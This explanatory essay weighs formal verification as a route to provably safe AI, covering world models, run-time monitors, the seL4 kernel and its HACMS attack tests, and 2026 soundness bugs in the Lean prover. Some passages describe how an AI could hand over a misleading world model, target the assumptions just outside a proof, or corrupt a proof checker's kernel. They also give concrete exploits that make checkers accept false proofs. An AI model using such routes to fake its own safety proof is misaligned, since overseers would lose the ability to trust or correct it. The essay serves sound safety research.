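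*The worst threats are too complicated to model.* Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to people could require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of about 2 billion atoms, which they chose because it is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, says that a machine able to prove DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Misinformation may be even harder to model, because the maker of a chatbot doesn't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech.

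Defenders reply that many useful claims are much simpler than this. A DNA synthesiser can refuse every order containing a sequence on a list of known pathogens by comparing strings of letters, without simulating a human body. This works for known pathogens, but Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted design software to release no molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans. A newly designed virus would not be on the list, and deciding whether an unlisted sequence is dangerous again requires modelling the biology.

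Omohundro makes a more general form of this reply in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. He writes that the aim is to put bounds on what a system can do, not to simulate it. An engineer who wants to know that a lift cable will hold needs only a minimum strength for cables of that type, not the position of every atom. Omohundro sees a weakness in this approach when there is an adversary. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but someone who tampers with the steel during manufacture can make those models false. He therefore wants the models to include the ways their assumptions might fail, which requires someone to think of those ways.

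*Nobody can measure the starting state exactly.* Even with perfect laws, a prediction requires a description of the current state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Defenders of proofs can again use ranges, because a proof that holds for every starting state in a range doesn't require anyone to know the actual one. This works for a battery's charge, but it works badly for systems in which small initial differences grow large, because the range of possible outcomes soon includes disasters.

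Some defenders add that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, but a model based on correct physics can still leave out an important course of events. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives the example of Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, vapours from the fuel and the oxidiser leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics but had not considered this sequence of events.

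*AI helps with proving more than with modelling.* Tegmark reported in a November 2025 talk that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write a program along with its proof, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of the time in Lean. Those figures are probably too low by now. A small program can immediately check whether a proof is valid, so an AI can try thousands of times and learn from each failure. A world model has no such checker, and people discover its mistakes through experiments or when something happens that the model ruled out.

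Even computers, which people designed and which follow written rules, take a lot of work to describe formally. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, list the successful formal descriptions of processors, programming languages and other computing infrastructure, and say that each took a large group of researchers many years. They also want engineers to test such descriptions against the real systems, because a description can be wrong.

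The critic also argues that help from AI will come too late, since an AI with the abilities of a human expert would be no better at modelling than the experts who have already spent millions of hours on it. This is the weakest part of the case, because thousands of copies of an expert working day and night could do much that the existing experts have not had time for, although they would still have to wait for experiments.

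*Nobody can tell from a proof alone that the machine in front of them is the one it describes.* A mathematician in another country can check a proof of a theorem without trusting its author. A proof about a DNA synthesiser describes wires and transistors, and the buyer has to find out whether this particular machine matches the description, with no manufacturing defect or secret extra part. This is harder for a chatbot user, because the machine is at the other end of an internet connection. The critic concludes that such proofs would have to come with continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly agree, which is why they emphasise hardware that detects tampering. The buyer therefore relies on inspection, and the proof can't show whether the inspectors did their job.

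### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds objects that combining a world model, a specification and a verifier moves the problem without solving it. A developer who has proved an AI safe within a model must still persuade everyone that the model is close enough to reality. He would prefer the developer to spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. As an exercise, he asks what a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory would look like if they had to block dangerous outcomes without also blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, who studies how to prevent such outcomes. He turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but supports the research as one part of a varied portfolio.

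The defenders' best answer is that every safety method, including testing, relies on beliefs about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to recognise a test could make the beliefs behind testing false. With a world model, the beliefs are at least written down, so a critic can challenge them, as a regulator could challenge the island's range for wind. The defenders also cite bridges, where models have saved many lives without ever being complete. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern failure rate is under 0.4% per decade, a fall they credit to better theory.

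Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a developer to assign probabilities to several world models and average the risk over them. If the designers at Thule had done this with separate models for echoes from aircraft, meteors and the northern lights, the average would have accounted for their uncertainty about which model was right, but not for echoes from the moon. They could have added an entry for "something we haven't thought of" and guessed its probability at 1%. But such an entry makes no predictions, so a cautious verifier has to assume the worst about it, and the bound on the risk could never be lower than 1%.

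How much the proof adds to a good list of threats depends on where the danger lies. In software security, the rules of the system are known and the difficulty is tracing all their consequences, which proofs do well. With Mars landers and viruses, much of the danger lies in facts that nobody has written down, and there Hatfield-Dodds's advice seems better. Threat modelling doesn't solve the moon example either, but it takes less work and doesn't lead anyone to report a risk of zero.

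### People as a set of possible behaviours

The defenders' most useful tool is to prove a property for everything that people might do, so that nobody has to predict them. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react to what it sees, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1.5 seconds and 2 metres to stop. The only assumption about workers in the model is that they move at up to 2 metres per second, in any direction and for any reason. In 1.5 seconds a worker can cover at most 3 metres, so a robot that starts to react when somebody is 5 metres away will have stopped by the time they can reach it. The proof covers a worker who trips, one who is looking at a phone, and one who deliberately walks straight at the robot.

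But people can run. A worker running at 5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres while the robot is stopping, so the robot would have to start reacting when the worker is 9.5 metres away. If it can see only 5 metres ahead, as it might at a blind corner, it has to slow down to about 0.78 metres per second. Every addition to the list of possible behaviours restricts the robot in a similar way.

Worst-case assumptions about how people move are workable because people can only move so fast, but there is no similar limit on what they do with information. If the model of a chatbot's users includes every possible reaction, then for almost any answer, some user goes on to hurt somebody, and only a chatbot that never answers could be proved safe. For the chatbot to answer at all, the modeller has to leave some reactions out, which requires the kind of psychological knowledge that the method was supposed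 to make unnecessary.

### Does a dangerous AI imply a good model?

One reply would answer most of the objections if it worked. The argument is that an AI that can carry out a plan to take over the world must be able to predict the world well, so a good enough world model will exist by the time anybody needs one. *The Moonrise Problem*, an online essay that starts from Smith's paper, similarly assumes an AI that predicts the world well even in unfamiliar situations, on the grounds that an AI without this ability is probably not very dangerous yet.

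The argument counts against the view that modelling the world is impossible in principle, but it is much less useful for writing a safety proof.

A safety proof requires knowing every way that harm could happen, which is much more than an AI needs to know to carry out one harmful plan. An arsonist only has to know that petrol burns, but the fire officer who certifies the building has to know how a fire could start and spread in every room. Similarly, an AI could know enough to release a virus without knowing which of a thousand other actions would accidentally cause an epidemic.

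A system can also cause harm without making good predictions. The warning system at Thule was dangerous because its model was poor and it was connected to something powerful. An AI that controls enough machinery could cause a disaster through ignorance, even if no good model of the world existed anywhere.

Finally, the model would be inside the AI. A verifier needs it in a form that people can read and check, and an AI that wanted to mislead them could supply a version with something missing. To address this, *The Moonrise Problem* proposes finding the part of a trained network that represents, say, "a nuclear war has begun", and proving that the AI and the human brain represent the idea in matching ways. Nobody knows how to do this, and the essay presents its list of required theorems as tentative. Even with such a proof, the idea could stop fitting the world, as the words "car" and "truck"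 would stop being useful if manufacturers sold every size of vehicle in between. The essay suggests that the system could detect this and call in a human.

### Checking the model while the system runs

That suggestion is a kind of run-time monitoring, which the island's grid used when it compared sensor readings with the model and switched to the backup controller if they disagreed. In terms of M and W, the monitor detects when the world does something outside M. The proof no longer has to assume that the model will always be right, only that the backup will be safe from the moment the monitor detects that the model is wrong.

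Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that the AI continuously estimate how far its learned model is from the real environment. The verifier would act before the safety margin ran out, either by rejecting a change of behaviour or by sending the AI to collect more data. In his example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. Even without knowing about the forklifts, the verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the robot has too little experience of it.

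This improves on waiting for a surprise because it treats ignorance as a warning, but it is more a research agenda than a method. Delgrange says that present techniques either assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need the full dynamics of the environment, or fail on large problems. Current estimates of a model's error often assume that the AI will keep visiting the same situations, which stops being true once it learns to do something new.

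A harder limit is that the monitor may detect an error too late to prevent harm. Suppose the warehouse robot, relying on the walking-speed model, is moving at 2 metres per second when a runner comes round the corner 5 metres away. The monitor immediately detects that the model is wrong and triggers a stop, but the runner and robot collide about 0.7 seconds later, with the robot still moving at roughly 1.6 metres per second. If the first departure from the model is the catastrophe itself, no fallback can prevent it.

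The backup can also fail. Yudkowsky's example is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in 1976 and designed to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to help with its ageing battery, and the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, including one to fix the antenna. At Thule, by contrast, the backup worked because the people in the room knew where Khrushchev was, which the warning system's model did not include, and they had time to think.

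### A bet on a lock

Both sides have agreed on one small test. The projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed in 2024 included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet if, by the end of 2026, nobody has both produced a lock design with a formal proof that it can't be picked and made at least three working copies. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. If such a lock exists, Goldhaber wins if experts have seriously tried to pick it and failed by the end of 2027, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds. If the outcome is unclear, each gives half his stake to charity.

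Goldhaber later wrote that he put his chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. At the bet's odds, he needed a chance of about 9% to break even. Neither man had announced a result by July 2026. If nobody builds the lock in time, Hatfield-Dodds will win, but that result will mostly reflect a lack of effort.

An actual attempt would tell us more, but the discussion of the bet shows where the difficulty would lie. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro replied that security claims always apply to a stated class of attackers, and that for the most critical equipment the class should be anything that obeys the laws of physics. He suggested physically separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that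 checks it, so that an attacker who probes the keyhole learns nothing. The proof would then depend on a model of metal parts, their wear and the forces an attacker can apply to them, which would be much easier to get right than a model of everyone an advanced AI might affect.

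## Hardware and the running software

The gatekeeper on the island's power grid would be a computer program, and engineers prove things about the program's text. Before the program can block a command to the gas plant, a *compiler* has to translate that text into instructions for a particular processor. Boot code has to start the machine and load the instructions, and an operating system has to stop other programs from overwriting them. The *runtime*, code that comes with a programming language and does chores such as reserving memory, also has to work, as do the processor and the memory chips. All of these belong to the *trusted base*, the parts that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for its conclusion to be true of the real system.

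A single fault in the hardware or running software can make a system unsafe even if its proof is perfect. In the infusion pump example, one flipped bit in memory let a patient receive 18 mg when the limit was 10 mg.

### A kernel with a proof

The best-documented attempt to shrink the trusted base is seL4, the verified operating-system kernel whose remaining tests Klein listed for Paulson. Heiser (2026), one of its makers, explains in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Programmers usually expect one to three faults per thousand lines, so such a system contains thousands of faults. seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It keeps programs apart, controls which memory each may use, and passes messages between them. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, where their faults do less damage.

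The central theorem is *functional correctness*:

everything the kernel's C code can do is something its specification allows.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved this in *seL4* for the kernel's original 8,700 lines of C. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, whatever request a program sends it. The proof used the same method as the one for the pump's running total, but it needed more than 150 statements that every operation keeps true, many of them dependent on each other, while the pump needed only one.

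The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 11 person-years, plus another nine for tools that later projects could reuse. Students' projects and a move to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in the code before verification began in earnest. Verification then found 144 more, many of them typing errors.

The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Later proofs show that the specification enforces formal versions of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which matters because a kernel could exactly match a bad specification. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times the work, unless engineers can split the system into parts and verify them separately.

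### What its makers assume

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about them.

| Outside the proof | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors | It is correct |
| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | It leaves the kernel in the right starting state |
| Management of the processor's caches and address tables | It is correct and doesn't change what the kernel does |
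| Devices that write to memory directly, such as some network cards | They are absent or well behaved |
| Processor and memory | They match the formal model, nobody has tampered with them, and they run within their operating conditions |
| Timing and other side channels (confidentiality proof only) | The model includes every route by which information can leak |

The makers know the last assumption is false. Their theorem that secrets do not leak is still correct, but it covers only the routes in the model. The page has the sentence "You have to trust us" about one difficult part, the way the kernel's own memory accesses pass through the hardware's address translation. People had to work out the necessary conditions for this part themselves, and the proof checker could not detect a missing one.

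They deny that the list is a weakness, because the proof lets somebody who wants to trust the kernel concentrate on a few small, specific items instead of examining thousands of lines of code. That is a fair point, though the list is longer for many real computers. The proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and a version for several cores is still in progress. The proof for a newer version, which lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor safely, should be finished in 2027.

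### A helicopter under attack

seL4 has also faced people who were paid to break it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). In 2013 a hired team of attackers took over the computers of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 team, Boeing's engineers then did most of the work of rebuilding the mission computer on top of seL4. They split its software into compartments and left the camera in one that ran ordinary Linux, which they expected to have holes.

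DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the attackers then had six weeks and failed to get in. So the defenders gave them full control of the camera's compartment and access to all the code and documents, but the attackers could not get out of the compartment. In February 2017 the team repeated the attack in flight, with people aboard. At the DEF CON hackers' conference in 2021, DARPA invited anyone to try to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded.

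This is impressive, because the same attackers had beaten the old software and the defenders had made the second attempt easier. But a failed attack in a test shows only that these attackers did not find a way in. DARPA writes that the proof "mathematically guaranteed" that the attackers would stay in the compartment. The seL4 team is more careful. Most of the software on the vehicles had no proof, and the step from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal. Their worked example, a quadcopter with the same layout, also assumes the encryption is sound and leaves out radio jamming.

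An AI could run in such a compartment too, and isolation would stop it from taking over the machine. But the camera could still send false pictures to the rest of the helicopter, so another component checked its data before using it. Someone or something would likewise have to judge the AI's output.

### When the hardware departs from its description

Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if the hardware is faulty or if somebody can make it misbehave. One of his examples is Rowhammer. Memory chips store each binary digit as an electric charge, and the cells sit so close together that using one row very frequently can disturb the charge in the next. A program can then change data that it has no permission to change, even though the kernel's rules about who may write where are intact.

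The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which researchers disclosed in 2018, are a more serious problem for proofs because they arose partly from what the descriptions of processors left out. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether it will need them, and discards the results if it doesn't. The discarded work leaves traces in the processor's fast temporary memory, which other programs can detect by timing their own operations. The official description of a processor's instructions deliberately omits timing, so a proof that starts from this description can't rule out the leak, however carefully somebody checks it. The seL4 team is working on ways to block timing channels and to prove that these methods work.

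Google and Meta have reported that rare processor cores in their data centres make mistakes in particular calculations without signalling an error. A proof that a program adds correctly does not guarantee a correct sum when the program runs on one of these cores.

### Searching verified software for bugs

Several researchers have tried to find out where verified software goes wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program must have exactly one correct result, which takes care to ensure because the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effect is undefined. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran it and compared the results. If two compilers agreed and a third did not, the third was probably at fault.

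In three years, Csmith's makers reported more than 325 compiler bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning for some valid programs. One version of GCC, a popular compiler, evaluated 1 as greater than 255. CompCert, which comes with a proof that its output does what the source program says, also produced wrong code, but only because of bugs in parts the proof did not cover. The testers found none in the middle of the compiler, where the others had many. According to a passage from their paper quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), by early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. Csmith's programs contained no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so this result doesn't cover the whole language. Later versions of CompCert also had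 faults. A reply under *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Regehr, one of Csmith's makers, mentions cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error rather than producing a wrong program.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent although messages get lost and machines crash. Such systems are notoriously hard to get right. The researchers read the code, fed the systems bad network traffic and disk errors, and spent more than eight months looking specifically for faults in the verified protocols. They found 16 bugs:

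| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupted tool could pass an incorrect program |
| Connecting code between the verified part and the outside world | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |

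The faulty components were mostly a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware from their study, so the table can't show how many bugs those contained. Three prototypes are also a small sample. But unverified systems of this kind, even mature ones, have many protocol bugs, and a determined search found none in these three.

The newest case is the Lean-verified compression library that also had a missing specification. Ten AI agents wrote it as a version of zlib, a standard compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any data under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes another AI's attack on the library. The experimenter first removed all the theorems and documentation so the attacker would not learn the code was verified and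 give up early. In about 19 hours, 16 testing programs ran the library 105,823,818 times on deliberately strange inputs.

No memory errors turned up in the verified code, but one did in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program relies on. When a program requested nearly the largest amount of memory that a 64-bit number can express, the runtime added a few bytes for bookkeeping. The total went past the maximum and started again from zero, so the runtime reserved far too little space. The other fault was in the part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. That code did not check the size a file declared, so a tiny file with an enormous declared size made the program run out of memory and crash.

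A program can also differ from the version of it in the proof. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used tools that translate code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI provers help to prove it correct. Lean checks every proof, so it would catch an AI prover's mistake, but a mistake in the translation would leave a valid proof about a different program. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found such mismatches in one of the tools, and they used that tool only on simple functions that it translates reliably. Their method also doesn't cover "unsafe" Rust, in which the programmer switches off some of the language's protections. Lean's developers said in a 2026 talk that unsafe Rust accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software.

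In all these cases the faults clustered just outside the proof. This is partly to be expected if proofs work, since they remove the faults inside. It also happens because the people who write the connecting code have to guess how the outside world behaves, and the proof assumes their guesses are right. They might guess, for example, that the network never loses a message or that a file's stated size is correct. Ordinary bugs harm only people who happen to run into them, but an attacker or a capable AI that wanted to get around a safety proof would deliberately target the code and assumptions just outside it.

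### Numbers with gaps

Proofs about neural networks may not cover the arithmetic that computers perform. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers usually store *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest.

A tiny made-up network shows how rounding can break a proven property. Its input x lies between 0.6 and 1. The first layer adds 16,777,216 and the second subtracts it. In real arithmetic the output equals x, so it is easy to prove that the output is always above 0.5. But in a common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The first layer's sum therefore rounds down to 16,777,216, and the output is 0 for every input, even though the proof is valid for real arithmetic.

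Nobody would train this network on purpose, and real rounding errors are usually tiny. They matter when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin, or when someone searches for inputs where large numbers nearly cancel. The order of the sums also matters, and this network would have given the right answer if it had subtracted first and then added x. Chips that do many sums at once may do them in different orders, so the same network can be safe on one machine and unsafe on another.

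The same kind of gap has already broken a mathematical guarantee in practice. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that the published figures reveal almost nothing about any one person. The Lean talk mentions an attack by a researcher named Mironov that got around this protection by exploiting floating-point numbers. SampCert, a verified program with more than 12,000 lines of proof, addresses this problem by drawing its noise from whole numbers, and Amazon uses it in a commercial service. A verifier for neural networks can allow for the worst possible rounding at every step, but this loosens the bounds, so it can prove fewer true claims.

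### Moving the edge outward

Defenders of proof reply that the boundary between what is proved and what is trusted can be moved. In 2009 the seL4 team had to trust their compiler, a program of hundreds of thousands of lines. They have since built tools that compare the compiled kernel with the C code and prove that the two agree. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, this works for two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. The team has also proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, down to a detailed design. SampCert avoids the Lean compiler by using its own small translator. Such changes replace a large unverified component with a smaller one that must still be trusted. seL4, for instance, now relies on the automatic solvers that do the comparison and on a formal description of the processor.

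Klein and colleagues describe a proof that a processor called the AAMP7 keeps separate tasks from reading each other's data. The proof covered a design very close to the chip's internal instructions, and people compared the two by eye. Even if a machine made that comparison, the proof would apply to the design and not to the chip a factory makes from it.

Hardware that detects tampering would protect the chip after that, and Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware depends on it. It is still mostly a plan. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security needs most. A tamper-proof module for storing an AI's weights came eighth and formal verification of security properties ninth, both as things to be developed. (Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security.)

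A gatekeeper's guarantee depends on much less hardware and software than a proof about the AI itself does. The island's AI could run on thousands of unreliable chips with any amount of rounding, because the gatekeeper checks each plan the AI produces. Only the gatekeeper, the numbers it reads and the line to the gas plant have to be right, and engineers could run the gatekeeper on one simple computer with a verified kernel. A theorem about the AI's network would apply to the running system only if every one of those chips computed what the theorem describes.

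However much of the hardware a proof covers, it still rests on assumptions about physical material. A proof about a circuit treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off, but real transistors age, overheat and are occasionally hit by cosmic rays. The seL4 team accepts that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", and that engineers have to check the lowest assumptions by other means. Engineers can make failure very rare. Suppose three computers each check every plan and the majority decides. If each goes wrong in one hour out of a million, independently of the others, at least two go wrong in the same hour about three times in a trillion. That figure depends on the failures being independent, which they may not be if the three chips have the same design and run in the same hot room.

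## Proof checkers, axioms and unproved assumptions

Even on flawless hardware, a safety proof justifies confidence only if the program that checked it was right to accept it. People can rarely check the proof by reading it, because formal proofs have become very long. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, which would take about 450 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

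### Why a small kernel is enough

Nobody has to read those lines, because the kernel checks each one against a fixed list of rules and rejects the whole proof if any line breaks them. One rule allows the line Q if P and "if P then Q" are earlier lines. So it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a search program or a hostile AI wrote the proof. If the kernel works, the conclusion follows from the axioms, the few statements the system accepts without proof.

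Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, credits the idea to the computer scientist Robin Milner. In this approach, users can write their own code to help build proofs without putting correctness at risk, because only the kernel can turn a statement into a theorem. Lean also stores each proof in full, so that other programs can check it.

People still have to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms behind it. Lean prints this list on request, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms. These precautions matter more when AI writes the proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, AI-written Lean code has to pass some tests before anyone can rely on it, and nobody had yet run them systematically on these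 papers. (A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code.)

### From one falsehood to any theorem

A soundness bug does more damage than most software faults, because anyone can use one false statement to prove any other. Suppose the software in the infusion pump with a 10 mg limit has commanded 1,000 mg. If the checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1, one can multiply both sides by 990 to get 0 = 990, then add 10 to get 10 = 1,000. The checker would then accept a proof that the 1,000 mg dose equals 10 mg and is therefore within the limit.

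If a proof checker accepts both a statement P and its opposite, it can be made to accept any other statement Q. "P or Q" follows from P, and Q then follows because P is also false. Q could be "this AI will never kill anyone", so a fault that has nothing to do with AI or safety is enough to produce a proof of a false safety claim.

### The search for bugs in 2026

For years, people rarely found such bugs. Paulson estimated in January 2026 that people had found about one a decade in Isabelle, his own proof assistant, and about one a year in Rocq. These rates include only the bugs people noticed, and there may have been many more that nobody was looking for.

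AI made it much easier to search for flaws in proof checkers. In March, Claude Opus 4.6, working with tips from experts, found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, about as many as would have been found in seven years at the earlier rate. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but other models soon did. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, an attacker could exploit the bug only with a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

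Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on for nearly a century. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 goes to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Kumar's AI-assisted proof that the conjecture is false passed Lean's kernel.

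In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that when the kernel built a helper version of a certain complicated kind of definition, some parts dropped out before the kernel had checked them. An ill-formed expression hidden in those parts led to a proof of a falsehood. Lean's front end, which turns what users type into formal proofs, does check those parts, so the false proof had to bypass it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

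Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's models to search for more soundness bugs. The Lean (2026) release notes for 10 August list at least five, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Proofs exploiting two of the five could get past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might cheat, unless the user also ran a second checker. The Lean (2026) notes for 21 August add three more bugs, one of them in the runtime.

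In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that Lean can accept a false proof without a fault in its kernel. Lean can work out the value of an expression by following its logical definition, or it can compile the expression and run it, which is faster. Trail of Bits asked for a one-byte piece of a text from an extremely distant position. By the logical definition the piece was empty, but the compiled code returned the entire text. Together, the two results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction.

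The kernel accepted this only because the proof included an extra axiom stating that the compiled result was correct. Lean listed four axioms instead of three, so a careful reader would have noticed. The vancomycin proof has a similar weakness because it relies on a separate solver. Lean's developers merged the first fix for the text fault about three hours after the report and the rest after five days.

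### Second checkers

A second checker is a separate program that checks the same proof. If someone else wrote it from scratch, a false proof has to exploit a fault in each program to pass both. The main second checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language than the official kernel.

Kumar's "disproof" got past both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. It contained an expression that the official kernel never inspected and that nanoda inspected but wrongly accepted because of an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and nanoda's current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that his AI model had seen Chen's report. In the Lean (2026) release notes for the fix, the developers urged anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update both programs.

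Nanoda's record over that summer was otherwise fairly good:

| Fault in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of a definition (July, the Collatz "disproof") | Yes, in a week-old version with a separate bug |
| Further mistakes that an OpenAI model found (by 1 August) | No |
| Comparisons whose results depended on their order (August) | No |
| A faulty test of whether an expression is a statement (August) | Yes |
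| A counter that overflowed and corrupted memory (August) | No |

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on 30 July, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. The table has several counterexamples, but people found these faults by deliberately looking for them, not because nanoda rejected somebody's ordinary proof.

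His other, stronger criticism is that Lean and Rocq have too much in their kernels. Their designers built in elaborate kinds of definition, while Isabelle's users laboriously derive the same features from a few simple axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. The Collatz bug and several of Rocq's past bugs were in these built-in features. Paulson is hardly neutral, but he recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness, and both have had fewer bugs than Isabelle.

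Extra checkers also help less when they aren't independent. Lean4lean, another checker for Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the kernel's code.

### Verified checkers and Gödel's theorem

A more ambitious defence is to prove the checker correct. In October 2026 Lean began to ship con-leche, a kernel that Claude models wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Lean's main mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

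The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but users must still trust the compiler and the runtime. So Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof that exploits a fault in Lean's compiler probably won't also work on the Rust version, because it uses a different compiler.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a false proof through. This would make the kernel a good first target for an AI that wanted to corrupt every later proof. Users can now run all the kernels on the same proof with one command, which makes such an attack harder because the other kernels would also have to accept any false proof that con-leche accepted.

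Con-leche's proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from its axioms. Some assumption of this kind always remains because, by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms can prove its own consistency if a computer could list the axioms and they are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A stronger system can prove it, but then the stronger system's consistency has to be assumed. This matters little for AI safety. Mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, and the Lean bugs of 2026 were mistakes in programs. A proof about a pump or a battery needs only the simple arithmetic that engineers already rely on to design bridges.

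### An AI that writes its own safety proof

How much checker bugs matter depends on who writes the proof. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for 14 September, the three faults from August all required a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only when a proof comes from an untrusted source. McCarthy thought a checker's bugs were unlikely to make it accept bad proofs, which was reasonable for honest authors. But if an advanced AI writes the proof of its own safety, people are unsure whether they can trust the author.

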